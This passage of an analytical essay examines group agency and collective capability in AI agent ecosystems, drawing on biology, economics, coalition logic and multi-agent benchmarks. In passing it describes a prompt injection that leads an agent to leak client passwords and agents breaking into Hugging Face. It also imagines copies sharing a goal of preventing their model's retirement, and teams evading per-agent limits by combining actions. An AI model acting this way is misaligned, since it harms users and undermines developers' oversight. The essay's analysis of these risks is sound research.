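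Okasha gives two real examples of organisms that partly lack unity. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome whose genes disrupt the production of sperm with a Y chromosome. This benefits the X chromosome but harms the fly, which is left with far fewer working sperm. The other example is an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The rest of the ant's behaviour helps it survive, so a biologist who assumes that the ant has one goal won't understand why it climbs.

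An AI team can have the same problem. If one agent reads a malicious instruction hidden on a web page, the team may do useful work all day and then send the client's passwords to a stranger. We would misunderstand the team if we looked for one goal behind both actions.

Such cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways to suppress internal conflict. In fair meiosis, for example, the two copies of a gene have an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm cell, so a gene usually does well only if the whole organism does. Okasha also argues that a single trait can have a function, but only a whole organism can have a goal, and only if its traits mostly work toward the same end. By analogy, every agent in an AI ecosystem could have a clear function without the ecosystem having a goal.

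Okasha applied the requirement to groups in the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha holds that members' selfish interests usually destroy a group's unity, so only groups resembling a superorganism are properly agents. Wilson doubts that the requirement can settle what counts as an agent. If it allowed no conflict, few organisms would qualify, because genetic conflict like the fruit fly's occurs in many species. If it allows some conflict, unity is a matter of degree, and it becomes unclear where agency stops. Wilson adds that we ordinarily count people as agents despite a lot of disunity, except in extreme cases.

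List and Okasha disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different things. List holds that even bitter disagreement among members doesn't count against a group's agency. Directors can argue for a month about opening a factory and then open it, and the company's actions will still fit together because everyone will work to make it succeed. Okasha's requirement is about conflict between what the parts do, as when the sales department keeps promising products that the engineers refuse to build. A group can therefore survive a great deal of disagreement if it has some way of settling it, much as an organism survives because it suppresses most conflict among its genes.

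### Organisations and markets

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that a market doesn't need to settle disagreements about goals. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) contrasts markets with deliberate organisations, such as firms, which rest on agreement about common ends and can rank those ends and spend money accordingly. A market order, which Hayek calls a *catallaxy*, has no such ranking. Its members are "means-connected" but not "ends-connected", meaning that they use each other's goods and knowledge without sharing each other's aims. For example, a shoe manufacturer doesn't know that Jones needs shoes, only that traders will buy a certain number at a certain price.

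This makes it hard to say what a market maximises. Suppose an economy could produce a lot of bread and a little beer, or the reverse, without wasting anything. Both outcomes are efficient, because nobody could have more of one product without someone having less of the other. But unless people agree on how much bread is worth how much beer, there is no answer to which total is larger. Hayek also says that a market can't ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones, because it contains no single ordering of needs.

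Hayek regards all this as a great advantage of markets. Many people reject the politics he builds on it, but his description of markets can still be right, and it gives a good reason to doubt that an ecosystem of trading AI agents has an overall goal.

It is less reassuring about safety than it sounds, though. Hayek says the members of a market society do share one chief purpose, which is to preserve an order that helps all of them pursue their own aims. AI agents with incompatible final goals might likewise all benefit from cheaper computing power, access to more accounts and fewer restrictions on what they may buy. If instrumental convergence is correct, agents that disagree about almost everything else will agree that resources are valuable. They still might not work together to get them, because each agent would benefit from looser restrictions no matter which agent brought them about,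 and so has a reason to leave the work to the others.

### How majority voting can lead a group in a circle

A group whose members want different things needs some rule for choosing. Majority voting is the obvious one, but it can fail even when every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three agents have to choose a cloud provider, and rank the three candidates as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
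|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | P | Q | R |
| Agent 2 | Q | R | P |
| Agent 3 | R | P | Q |

The team currently uses P. A broker offers to move it to R for $10, and agents 2 and 3 outvote agent 1. The broker then offers to move it from R to Q for another $10, and agents 1 and 2 vote in favour. Finally, agents 1 and 3 vote to move from Q to P, again for $10. The team is back where it started and has lost $30, and the broker can begin again.

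Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It is the counterpart for preferences of the discursive dilemma, which concerns judgments. No single ranking can explain the team's votes, because P would have to rank above Q, Q above R, and R above P. A team that kept a record might notice what was happening and refuse the third offer. That would protect its money, but it would be stuck with Q even though most members prefer P, and the majority's preferences would still be inconsistent.

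### How vetoes can prevent this without creating a single goal

A group that requires unanimity can't fall into the trap. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses this fact to argue that a system can be coherent without having one goal. A *subagent* is a part of a system that is itself an agent. Imagine a system with two, one of which cares only about speed and the other only about accuracy. They have three possible designs for a program:

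| Design | Value to the speed subagent | Value to the accuracy subagent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| A-minus | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 |

The system switches designs only if the switch makes neither subagent worse off. A broker who wants to exploit the system would try to move it from A to B and then from B to A-minus, leaving it with a worse version of what it had. But the accuracy subagent vetoes the move from A to B. If the system starts with B, the speed subagent vetoes moves to A and A-minus. No other sequence of offers would work either, because the system could only end up with something worse for both subagents than it started with by accepting at least one switch that made a subagent worse off.

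Yet the system has no complete ranking. It prefers A to A-minus, because A is better for both subagents, but it has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. Given a choice between A and B, it keeps whichever it already has. We can't treat the missing preferences as ties. If A tied with B, and B tied with A-minus, then A would tie with A-minus, but the system prefers A. So no utility function, which would give each design one number, describes what the system does.

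Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite number of options. The number of members needed is called the *order dimension*, which is two in our example. It is the smallest number of scales for which the system prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on every scale.

Markets are Wentworth's main application. Traders accept only deals that benefit them, so each has a veto over its own trades. What the market will buy also depends on which traders have become rich. Optimists about coffee can buy more of it from an outsider if they have made money than if pessimists have, even if current prices are the same in both cases. Wentworth calls such preferences *path-dependent*. Someone would lose from any change in the distribution of wealth, so the traders would never all agree to one, and the market can't rank the two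 distributions.

### What this kind of coherence assumes

Wentworth's argument covers only preferences without uncertainty, and he leaves the general case open. This restriction matters for markets because when traders disagree about the facts, an outsider can collect fees on trades that cancel out, even though each trader has a veto. Suppose a token costs $10. One trader expects it to rise to $12 and another expects it to fall to $8, so the second sells it to the first, and each pays the exchange a fee of 50 cents. The next week they change their minds and trade it back at the same price, paying the same fees. Both agreed to both trades, but together they have lost $2 and the token is back with its original owner.

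The system can also miss gains. If it has A-minus and someone offers B, the accuracy subagent refuses. If someone would then have offered A for B, the system has missed the chance to move from A-minus to A, which both subagents wanted. Nate Soares makes a similar point in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Wentworth's side accepts that competition eliminates systems that others can drain of resources, but sees no similar pressure against path dependence. Soares's side replies that systems would avoid path dependence so as not to miss gains.

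Soares convinced Wentworth, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that subagents can improve their position by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose that half the time our system has A-minus and is offered B, and half the time it has B and is offered A. With vetoes, it always keeps what it has, which is worth 1.75 on average to each subagent. If the accuracy subagent agrees to accept the first offer and the speed subagent agrees to accept the second, the average rises to 2 for both.

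If offers of A are twice as common as offers of B, the same contract would leave the speed subagent worse off. It would do better to give up its veto with a probability of one half. The system would then have B exactly as often as before, but A instead of A-minus the rest of the time, so both subagents would gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents have a reason to keep making such contracts until the system has a single utility function.

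This could matter for AI ecosystems because agents that started with different goals could bargain their way to a common one. That goal would reflect the participating agents' interests in proportion to their bargaining power, and would give no weight to people whom none of the agents represented. But the argument needs strong assumptions. The contract must still bind the speed subagent once it has B and would rather keep it. The subagents must also have similar expectations about future offers, and gain more from the contract than they lose by negotiating it. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists deny that real markets behave like one such agent, and ask why, in that case, nobody has made a fortune by arranging the missing contracts. A plausible answer is that the contracts are expensive and hard to enforce. AI agents might find them cheaper, since software can carry out some agreements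 automatically, though nobody has shown this.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) collects and disputes many statements of the underlying claim that an agent must either maximise a utility function or do worse than it could have done. An agent that looks ahead could take B because it knows that A may follow, and could refuse to end up with anything worse than an option it had turned down. It would never be left with A-minus when it could have had A, and it still wouldn't rank A against B. So a system under pressure to avoid waste may become more coherent without acquiring a single goal.

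Coherence of this kind is not enough to make a market an agent. Even a stone avoids money pumps, as does a committee whose members veto everything. The system in our example does have some preferences, because it will always take A over A-minus. But an agent also has to represent its situation and act to change it, and our system only accepts or rejects what someone offers it. Wentworth's argument removes the objection that a market can't be an agent because every coherent agent must have a single utility function. It doesn't show that a market has the beliefs or initiative that List's conditions also require.

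### Agents made of agents

If coherent systems can have conflicting parts, we would like a theory that describes the parts and the whole together. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) calls for one, and compares the situation to the period before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for it. The theory should meet three requirements:

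- It should describe agents at every level with the same kind of mathematical object, so that a company and its employees are both agents in the same sense.
- It should be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- Its objects should have something like beliefs and goals, and not just actions.

Kulveit hopes such a theory could even define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. For now, Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide whether a collective is an agent, and admits having no satisfactory general answer.

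A sceptical review posted under the essay offers a toy model in which an agent has *intent* if we can find beliefs and a utility function that make its decision the single best one. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose to flip. Each agent can have intent, for example if it believes the other would exploit any fixed choice, but the pair can't. Flipping two coins gives the average value of the four possible outcomes, which is never higher than the value of the best one, so whatever its goal, the pair could do at least as well by picking an outcome. A pair of agents with intent therefore doesn't always have collective intent. The model is extremely simple, as the reviewer says, and its definition of intent is also too broad. If two strangers both happen to choose heads, the pair has collective intent, because we can invent a goal of getting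 two heads.

*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) starts from Ngo's earlier argument that a single AI's goals may become more systematic as it becomes more intelligent, until it pursues one simple goal at the expense of everything else. An AI might avoid this outcome if it were a coalition. Ngo assumes that an agent's goals act like self-interested subagents, that they bargain with a further goal of making the whole system more systematic, and that outside incentives influence the bargaining without dominating it. A weak subagent could then keep its influence because it had secured a promise while it still had some power. Ngo's examples include people who honour the wishes of their younger selves, and the United States, which balances the rights of its states against the benefits of central government.

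Such a coalition need not maximise expected utility. If two subagents both want the only ticket to a concert, they might prefer tossing a coin for it to giving it to either of them outright, because the toss is fair. An expected utility maximiser can't strictly prefer the toss, because the toss's expected utility lies between the utilities of the two outcomes. Ngo draws on Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory, for reasons like this.

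Ngo raises serious objections to all three assumptions. The assumption that parts of an AI would understand their situation well enough to protect themselves is speculative. Training might change a system's goals whether or not its parts agreed. A more intelligent successor might break promises its less intelligent predecessor made. Ngo also worries that a coalition in which many parts influence every decision could become as dysfunctional as an old bureaucracy. One reader complained that the essay doesn't explain what a goal is, which is a fair criticism because the theory is about bargaining between goals.

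The third assumption is the hardest to apply to an AI ecosystem. Inside one AI, outside incentives might matter less than the balance between its parts. In a competitive market, a trading agent that kept an expensive promise could lose users to one that didn't. An ecosystem might need an institution to enforce agreements before it could become a coalition in Ngo's sense, and it would then be much more organised than a market of strangers.

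### Where a group agent begins and ends

We can't ask whether a group has a unified purpose until we know who and what belongs to it. The ant is in conflict with itself if the fluke counts as part of it, and the victim of an outsider if not. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, argues that a real agent draws this boundary itself. The processes that make it up produce and sustain the whole, which runs down or fails if any of them stops. An organism has to keep replacing its material, unlike a rock, which lasts as long as its physical bonds hold. A company likewise replaces its staff, which is why Apple carried on after Steve Jobs died. A company's customers are essential to its survival, but they are part of its environment, as food is part of an animal's.

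Lewis-Martin uses the boundary to distinguish group agents from groups of friends or readers, which depend on their members' attitudes. A majority of a company's employees may strike against it, which they would never need to do if its goals were simply their own.

The self-maintenance account gives us a useful way to identify a group, against the view that observers can draw boundaries wherever they like, but it is difficult to apply strictly. A company can close a department and survive, so we have to decide which processes are essential. A busy market also helps to sustain itself, because traders go where they expect to find other traders, but this doesn't show that the market has a goal. Lewis-Martin still regards talk of what the market demands as metaphor, which is consistent with the account because an agent must also act according to its own goals or norms.

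For AI systems, a practical version of the test is to remove a part and see what the rest of the system does. If one agent on a coding team crashes and the others reassign its work, restore its files and start a replacement, they are maintaining the team. If a human engineer has to do this every time, then either the engineer belongs to the team or the team isn't yet an agent by this standard.

### The software team and the trading market

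The software team has a common task, but its detection target conflicts with its cost limit, because any program within the limit would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. If one coder could veto any loss of accuracy and another any increase in cost, the team would keep whichever program it wrote first, which would make it impossible to exploit but useless to the client. The project manager could end the deadlock by choosing one requirement, but might not choose the one that matters more to the client.

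The **trading market** comes close to Hayek's description. Its agents had no common ranking of ends, although most would have benefited from lower fees. It may have lacked even the coherence that Wentworth ascribes to markets. Some agents were buying while others were selling, and every trade carried a fee, so the agents as a group were paying to move tokens back and forth, much like the two traders who kept changing their minds.

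### A million copies with similar goals

The million copies may have more similar goals than the members of any company, but nothing organises them. Biologists have debated a similar case. A herd in which every deer runs fast can be called a fast herd, but it may be just a herd of fast deer. Okasha uses this distinction to argue that a trait of genetically identical animals belongs to the individuals unless it has some social aspect.

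Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, disagrees. The members of a clonal group have the same evolutionary interests as the group itself. Treating the group as the agent therefore leads to the same testable predictions as treating each member as an agent, and Gardner considers both descriptions equally valid. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, for example, we can say that the cell is furthering its own genetic interests or that the body is responding to an infection.

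Gardner's argument applies to the copies only if they really have the same goal, and the same training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two users want to rent the same flat, and each asks a copy of the model to write an application. Both copies have the goal "help my user", but "my user" refers to a different person for each copy, so they are competing. If we treated them as one agent that wants to help users, we would expect a compromise. In fact each will try to write the better application, as we would expect if we treated them as separate agents.

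A flaw in training could give the copies a goal that doesn't refer to any particular copy or user, such as preventing the developer from retiring the model. Every copy would then aim for the same outcome, no matter which copy brought it about. They would meet the first component of Okasha's unity of purpose better than almost any human group. They could also coordinate a little without communicating, because each could expect the others to reason exactly as it did.

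But this works only when all the copies should do the same thing. Suppose a million copies want exactly one of them to send a message. If they all reason alike, either all of them will send it or none will. They can do better if each decides at random whether to send it. The best probability is one in a million, which gives a 37% chance that exactly one copy sends the message, a 37% chance that none does and a 26% chance that several do. And if only one copy sends the message and it fails to arrive, the others won't know to try again. Pettit requires a group agent to pursue its goals flexibly across different situations. However much they agree, a million copies that can't divide up work or learn from each other's failures are very poor at this.

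The copies also fail Lewis-Martin's test. They do nothing to sustain each other, and what keeps all of them running is the developer's computers.

If each copy had a long memory of its own, and users kept the copies they liked and deleted the rest, the copies would gradually come to differ and compete. This would weaken the biological case for treating them as one agent, because Gardner allows us to treat a group as an agent only when selection among its members is absent or negligible. A channel of communication would strengthen the case for treating them as one agent, as it did for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, most of which ran on a single model. Their message board didn't give them a common final goal, but it connected them by means, in Hayek's terms, and within days this gave the near-copies some of the organisation they had lacked.

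## Capability that belongs to a collective

The near-copies that broke into Hugging Face were more capable as a group because they shared discoveries that each would otherwise have had to make alone. We can study this kind of ability without first deciding whether the group has goals.

### What it means for a group to be able to do something

*Collective capability* is what a set of agents can bring about together, whether or not any member could do so alone. To make "can" precise, we can use coalition logic, which the logician Marc Pauly set out in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). It treats a situation as a game in which all the players move at once and their combined moves determine the outcome. A coalition *C* is any set of players, and *X* is a set of outcomes. *C* is *effective* for *X* if it can guarantee an outcome in *X*, which means:

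*C* has a joint action σ such that, for every joint action τ of the other players, the outcome of σ and τ is in *X*.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. In rock, paper, scissors, every move has another that beats it, but no single move beats them all, so you can't guarantee a win.

*A Logic of Inability* (2026) calls this one-step enforceability because the definition covers only one round of moves. For longer tasks, we can replace the actions with strategies, which specify what each member does in every situation that might arise. No AI team succeeds every time, so we should also relax the "guarantee" requirement and ask whether the coalition can bring about *X* with at least, say, 90% probability.

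The definition is very broad in what it counts as a coalition. All the drivers in a country are effective for blocking every motorway tomorrow morning, since each only has to stop. Any large set of AI agents has alarming abilities in this sense. The drivers, though, have no plan to block the motorways and no easy way to agree on one.

### Having a winning strategy and finding it

Suppose that *n* agents must all pick the same one of two options, A or B, and can't communicate. In coalition logic, they count as able to do this, because "everyone picks A" always works, and so does "everyone picks B". But if each agent picks at random, they all pick A with probability (1/2)ⁿ and all pick B with the same probability, so their chance of success is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 50% for two agents and about 0.2% for ten.

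Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, traces the problem to coalition logic's hidden assumption that members of a coalition can communicate reliably. Hawke adds a second notion of ability for two players who share a goal but can't communicate. If each chooses between A and B, and they fail only when both pick B, each will pick A because it ensures success whatever the other does. Each will also pick A if they succeed only when both do, because B ensures failure. But they can't guarantee success when several joint strategies would work and a mixture of them would not, as when they succeed only by making the same choice.

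This changes how abilities combine. In coalition logic, if one agent can guarantee one result and another agent can guarantee a second, the two together can always guarantee both. Without communication, they may not be able to. By picking B, the first agent can rule out the outcome where it picks A and the second picks B. The second agent can likewise pick B to rule out the outcome where it picks A and the first picks B. To rule out both, they have to match, which they can't reliably do.

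Communication isn't always enough either. Hawke imagines two generals who can talk freely but can win only by attacking during the changing of the guard, and neither knows when that is.

Copies of one model have an advantage in the matching task because they tend to answer alike. If each agent picks A with probability *q*, the chance of a match is *q*ⁿ + (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Ten copies that each pick A 99% of the time will match 90% of the time. A million copies would all match only 37% of the time, even if each failed to pick A only once in a million attempts. However, few real tasks require every copy to take part.

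A group has a *latent* capability to bring about a result if some joint strategy of its members would achieve it. The capability is *usable* if something also makes the members reasonably likely to find and follow such a strategy. Sometimes a single message from an outsider, such as "everyone pick A", can make a latent capability usable.

### Capabilities that add up and capabilities that depend on organisation

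A thousand people can carry more bricks than one person, and an orchestra can play a symphony that no musician could play alone. Both are collective capabilities, but only the second depends on how the members work together. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gives four tests for telling such cases apart. A property of a whole is *aggregative*, according to Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, if it meets all of these conditions:

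1. **Intersubstitution.** The property stays the same if we rearrange the parts or swap them for equivalent ones.
2. **Size scaling.** Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
3. **Decomposition and reaggregation.** The property stays the same if we divide the whole into groups of parts and put them back together.
4. **Linearity.** The parts neither help nor hinder each other in producing the property.

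Mass passes all four tests, but an electronic oscillator's ability to oscillate does not, because it requires a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor in the right circuit, and none of them oscillates by itself. We can apply the same tests to the financial report that four specialised AI agents produce together in Tomašev and colleagues' example.

| Condition | Questions that a million copies answer in an hour | A financial report by four agents |
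|---|---|---|
| Intersubstitution | Swapping two copies changes nothing | The agent that runs code can't replace the one that reads filings |
| Size scaling | More copies answer more questions | Without the agent that reads filings, there are no figures to analyse |
| Decomposition and reaggregation | The totals of two halves add up | Neither half of the team writes half a report |
| Linearity | Copies don't affect each other's work | Each agent needs the others' results |

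Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails at least one of the tests. We can still explain such a property by the system's parts and their arrangement, as engineers do completely with an oscillator. The individualist's claim that a group's ability is shorthand for what its members can do is therefore only partly right. We can explain the report by what the four agents do, as long as we include who passes what to whom, but we can't find out whether they can write it by testing each agent separately and adding up the scores.

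Wimsatt also warns that a property may seem to add up only because we have held something fixed. If several ideal amplifiers are connected in series, the total amplification is the same in any order, but in a circuit with parallel branches the order can matter. Similarly, the combined effect of a million copies' answers may not be a simple sum, even if the number of answers is. If each copy advised its user to sell the same stock, the first hundred sales might barely move the price, and the rest might cause a crash.

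Organisation can also make a whole less than the sum of its parts. When salt dissolves in water, for example, the solution takes up less space than the two did separately. AI teams can likewise perform worse than their members.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that AGI may first appear in an organised network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI. Each agent would delegate the parts of a task it does badly to agents with better skills or tools, or buy those skills in a market.

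Their reasons for expecting this are mainly economic. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so companies will keep buying cheaper, specialised ones and will need ways to combine them. Standard protocols for communication between agents make combining them easier. AI agents also have some advantages over human staff, because they can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and can all report to one coordinator without layers of management.

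Such a network could be a group agent or something more like a market. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in the market version as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly direct and check the work. If AGI is a condition of an economy, as prosperity is, its arrival doesn't imply that there is a new agent with goals.

The network could also include people. If AI agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as moving equipment, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

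Patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. It could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for distributing tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose several signs to watch for:

- Networks of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.
- The most capable groups take on increasingly complex tasks.
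- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents form stable groups that exchange a lot of information and persist from task to task.

The last sign is the most relevant to group agency, since a market can become more capable without forming any such group. They also propose safeguards for markets of agents, partly because testing each agent on its own would not reveal what the network can do.

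The hypothesis is about the future, and it depends on individual agents still having large gaps in their abilities. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. The strongest models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If one model can do nearly everything, a network still saves money but has fewer gaps to fill. The first sign would also be harder to apply, because an agent that fails a task in ten minutes might finish it if given as much time and compute as the whole network.

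### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler had described a similar future several years earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that researchers usually picture superintelligent AI as the mind of a single rational agent. In his alternative, *comprehensive AI services*, general intelligence is a property of a whole system of services. One service might design circuits and another review contracts, while others would develop new services as needed. The system could then perform any task that a single AGI could. It could even improve AI without any service modifying itself, if one service proposed designs, another tested them and a third trained the resulting models.

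Drexler thinks that such a system need not behave like a single agent that maximises a utility function. Its providers compete, and each service works on a task with limited time and resources, so a service gains little from acquiring power. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes AI as "a resource, not a thing" and observes that systems made of many components have become dominant.

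Critics reply that people will want unified agents. Someone who wants an AI to make as much money as possible with hardly any supervision may prefer one agent to a set of services. An army might worry that services that have to coordinate will react too slowly. Drexler has accepted that developers will probably build general agents, and that language models may make this easier than he expected.

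Another objection is that AI services could still behave like one maximiser, even though some systems with many parts don't. The actor and critic each have a narrow job, but together they behave like one agent that maximises reward. Whether a collection of services does the same depends on how people connect them. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, which is generally sympathetic, adds that Drexler says too little about how a world of AI services could fail.

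Drexler makes a good case that a system can be extremely capable without being a unified agent. It is much less clear that no unified agent would develop within such a system, or that nobody would use its services to build one.

### When teams beat a single agent

Both proposals assume that dividing work among agents makes AI more capable, which isn't always true. A team usually uses more computing power than one agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. Researchers often measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes.

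There is a simple reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has read and worked out, and *M* the messages that members of a team write on the basis of *C*. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information. An ideal agent with access to *C* could always write the same messages itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this with questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using models from three families. The single agent was the best or statistically tied for the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

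The inequality assumes that the single agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. In an AI ecosystem, agents with different owners may have access to different databases and accounts, so their messages can contain information that no single agent had. Real models also use long texts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up with a single agent that uses its information badly enough.

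*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Teams and single agents had the same total number of working steps. Team members worked independently, discussed the task as equals, reported to a coordinator, or both discussed the task and reported to a coordinator. The table compares the average success rate of these teams with that of a single agent.

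| Type of task | Success rate of single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

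The changes are relative, so in financial analysis the best teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Teams did well when they could divide the task into independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another studied company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up the recipe for a stone wall, place the stones and build it. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and spent much of their budget discussing steps that needed little work.

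Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough, since the best teams for office tasks improved on a single agent's success rate of 62.9%. They also report that mistakes spread 17.2 times as much in independent teams as in a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, but teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

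The length of a task also matters. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A single agent becomes less reliable as it accumulates text (the attention tax). A team can give each part of the chain to an agent that starts without that text, but each summary one agent writes for the next may leave out something important (the handoff tax).

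They illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its chance of failing at a step is about 1% at first, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff has about a 2% chance of ruining the task. If a new agent takes over after every five transactions, their numbers give these chances of completing the whole ledger correctly:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
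|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible. They then measured both taxes for a real model on a ledger task and predicted that a team would start to win at about 10 transactions. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so we don't know whether the team starts to win at about 10.

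Longer chains are possible with more checking. Anchan and Sen report that Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step puzzle without an error by having several fresh agents vote on each step. But votes help less when copies of a model make the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, and on 30% of tasks all the copies succeed or fail together. Then all the copies will fail together on at least 3% of tasks, however many we run.

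Larger teams also take more work to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that developed web applications together. Each agent processed less text on average as teams grew to about eight agents, and more beyond that. This measures the processing used, so it doesn't show that teams of eight write the best software.

All these comparisons leave out time. A group of 700 agents working for an hour may use no more computing power than one agent working for a month, but defenders have only an hour to notice the group instead of a month.

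### Is the capability really the base model's?

In most of these experiments, every member of a team runs on the same base model, so one could object that the team has no ability of its own and only draws out what the model could already do.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence for this. Better AI models did better in every kind of organisation they tested. A statistical model that included only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents predicted 36.0% of the variation in new results. Adding the other measures, including how the agents coordinated, raised the figure only to 37.3%.

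But a base model does nothing by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines even a single agent as a model plus a *harness*, the code that writes its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of its work. If we credited the base model with everything the surrounding code makes possible, a single agent's abilities would not belong to the agent either.

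A better test is to keep the model fixed and change the organisation. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 scored 57.0 on a task that required a lot of reading. The same model scored 96.5 when an expert divided the task among agents, so the improvement came from the organisation. Teams that software had organised automatically failed at the task. Shen and colleagues also found that AI organisations could be more effective than single agents, even when the same model filled every role.

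The objection still has some force, because a single agent can sometimes get the same benefit by replacing finished work in the text it has to read with a summary. Some of what looks like collective capability is therefore good management of a model's limited attention. This explanation works less well for agents that have different information or permissions, or that have to act in many places at once. In an ecosystem with several base models, there is also no single model to credit with the capability.

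### Does capability require agency?

Coalition logic defines what a group can do in terms of actions and outcomes, without reference to the group's goals. A group can have a latent capability without any organisation. To use it, the members need something to guide them to a suitable strategy. This could be a manager, a market price or a message from outside, so the group need not be an agent.

The trading market had a lot of latent capability. For example, its agents could have made a token's price collapse by all selling it at once. Nothing in the market could choose that strategy, although many agents sometimes traded the same way within minutes of each other. Prices can make other capabilities usable, such as the ability to direct money to the tokens that traders value most, without anyone choosing a strategy.

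The software team has a manager that chooses its strategy, so many of its capabilities are usable. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that one agent with the same budget might do just as well on ordinary programming tasks. The sepsis task, however, has conflicting requirements, so the team lacks even a latent capability to meet them, and reorganising or enlarging the team would not give it one.

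The million copies have the most latent capability but are the least able to use it on their own. They exchange no messages, so they can act together only where they happen to respond alike. An instruction hidden on a website they all read could, within hours, coordinate them toward a goal chosen by whoever wrote it.

Agency matters more when someone resists. A group is effective for an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about whatever everyone else does, and against determined opponents this usually requires noticing what they do and changing the plan. If the copies' advice started a crash and the exchange stopped trading, the copies would carry on answering their users' questions, whereas an agent that wanted the crash would look for another exchange.

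## Misaligned teams made of aligned members

Organisation can give a team abilities its members lack, and can also change how well the team behaves. If a model reliably follows its developer's rules when working alone, will nine copies of it follow them when working together?

### Composition and division

Someone who says yes without further evidence may be committing the *fallacy of composition*, inferring that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. You can lift each brick in a wall with one hand, but you can't lift the wall. The *fallacy of division* is inferring that the parts have a property because the whole has it, for example that every brick in a heavy wall is heavy. Whether such an inference goes wrong depends on the property, since a wall of red bricks is red.

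Some alignment rules carry over from the members to the team. If no agent ever deletes a file without permission, the team never does either, because a team can delete a file only if one of its agents does. Rules about totals and combinations don't carry over. Eight agents that each keep to a limit of $100 can spend $800 between them, and two agents that each reveal half of a password together reveal all of it. The detection target in the sepsis task is also this kind of rule, because it applies to the finished program, which no single coder writes.

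*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports experiments in which changing only the order in which agents took part caused dramatic swings in the outcome, even though every agent had instructions to follow the same standards. Alignment therefore fails one of Wimsatt's tests for properties that simply add up, which is that rearranging the parts should not change the property.

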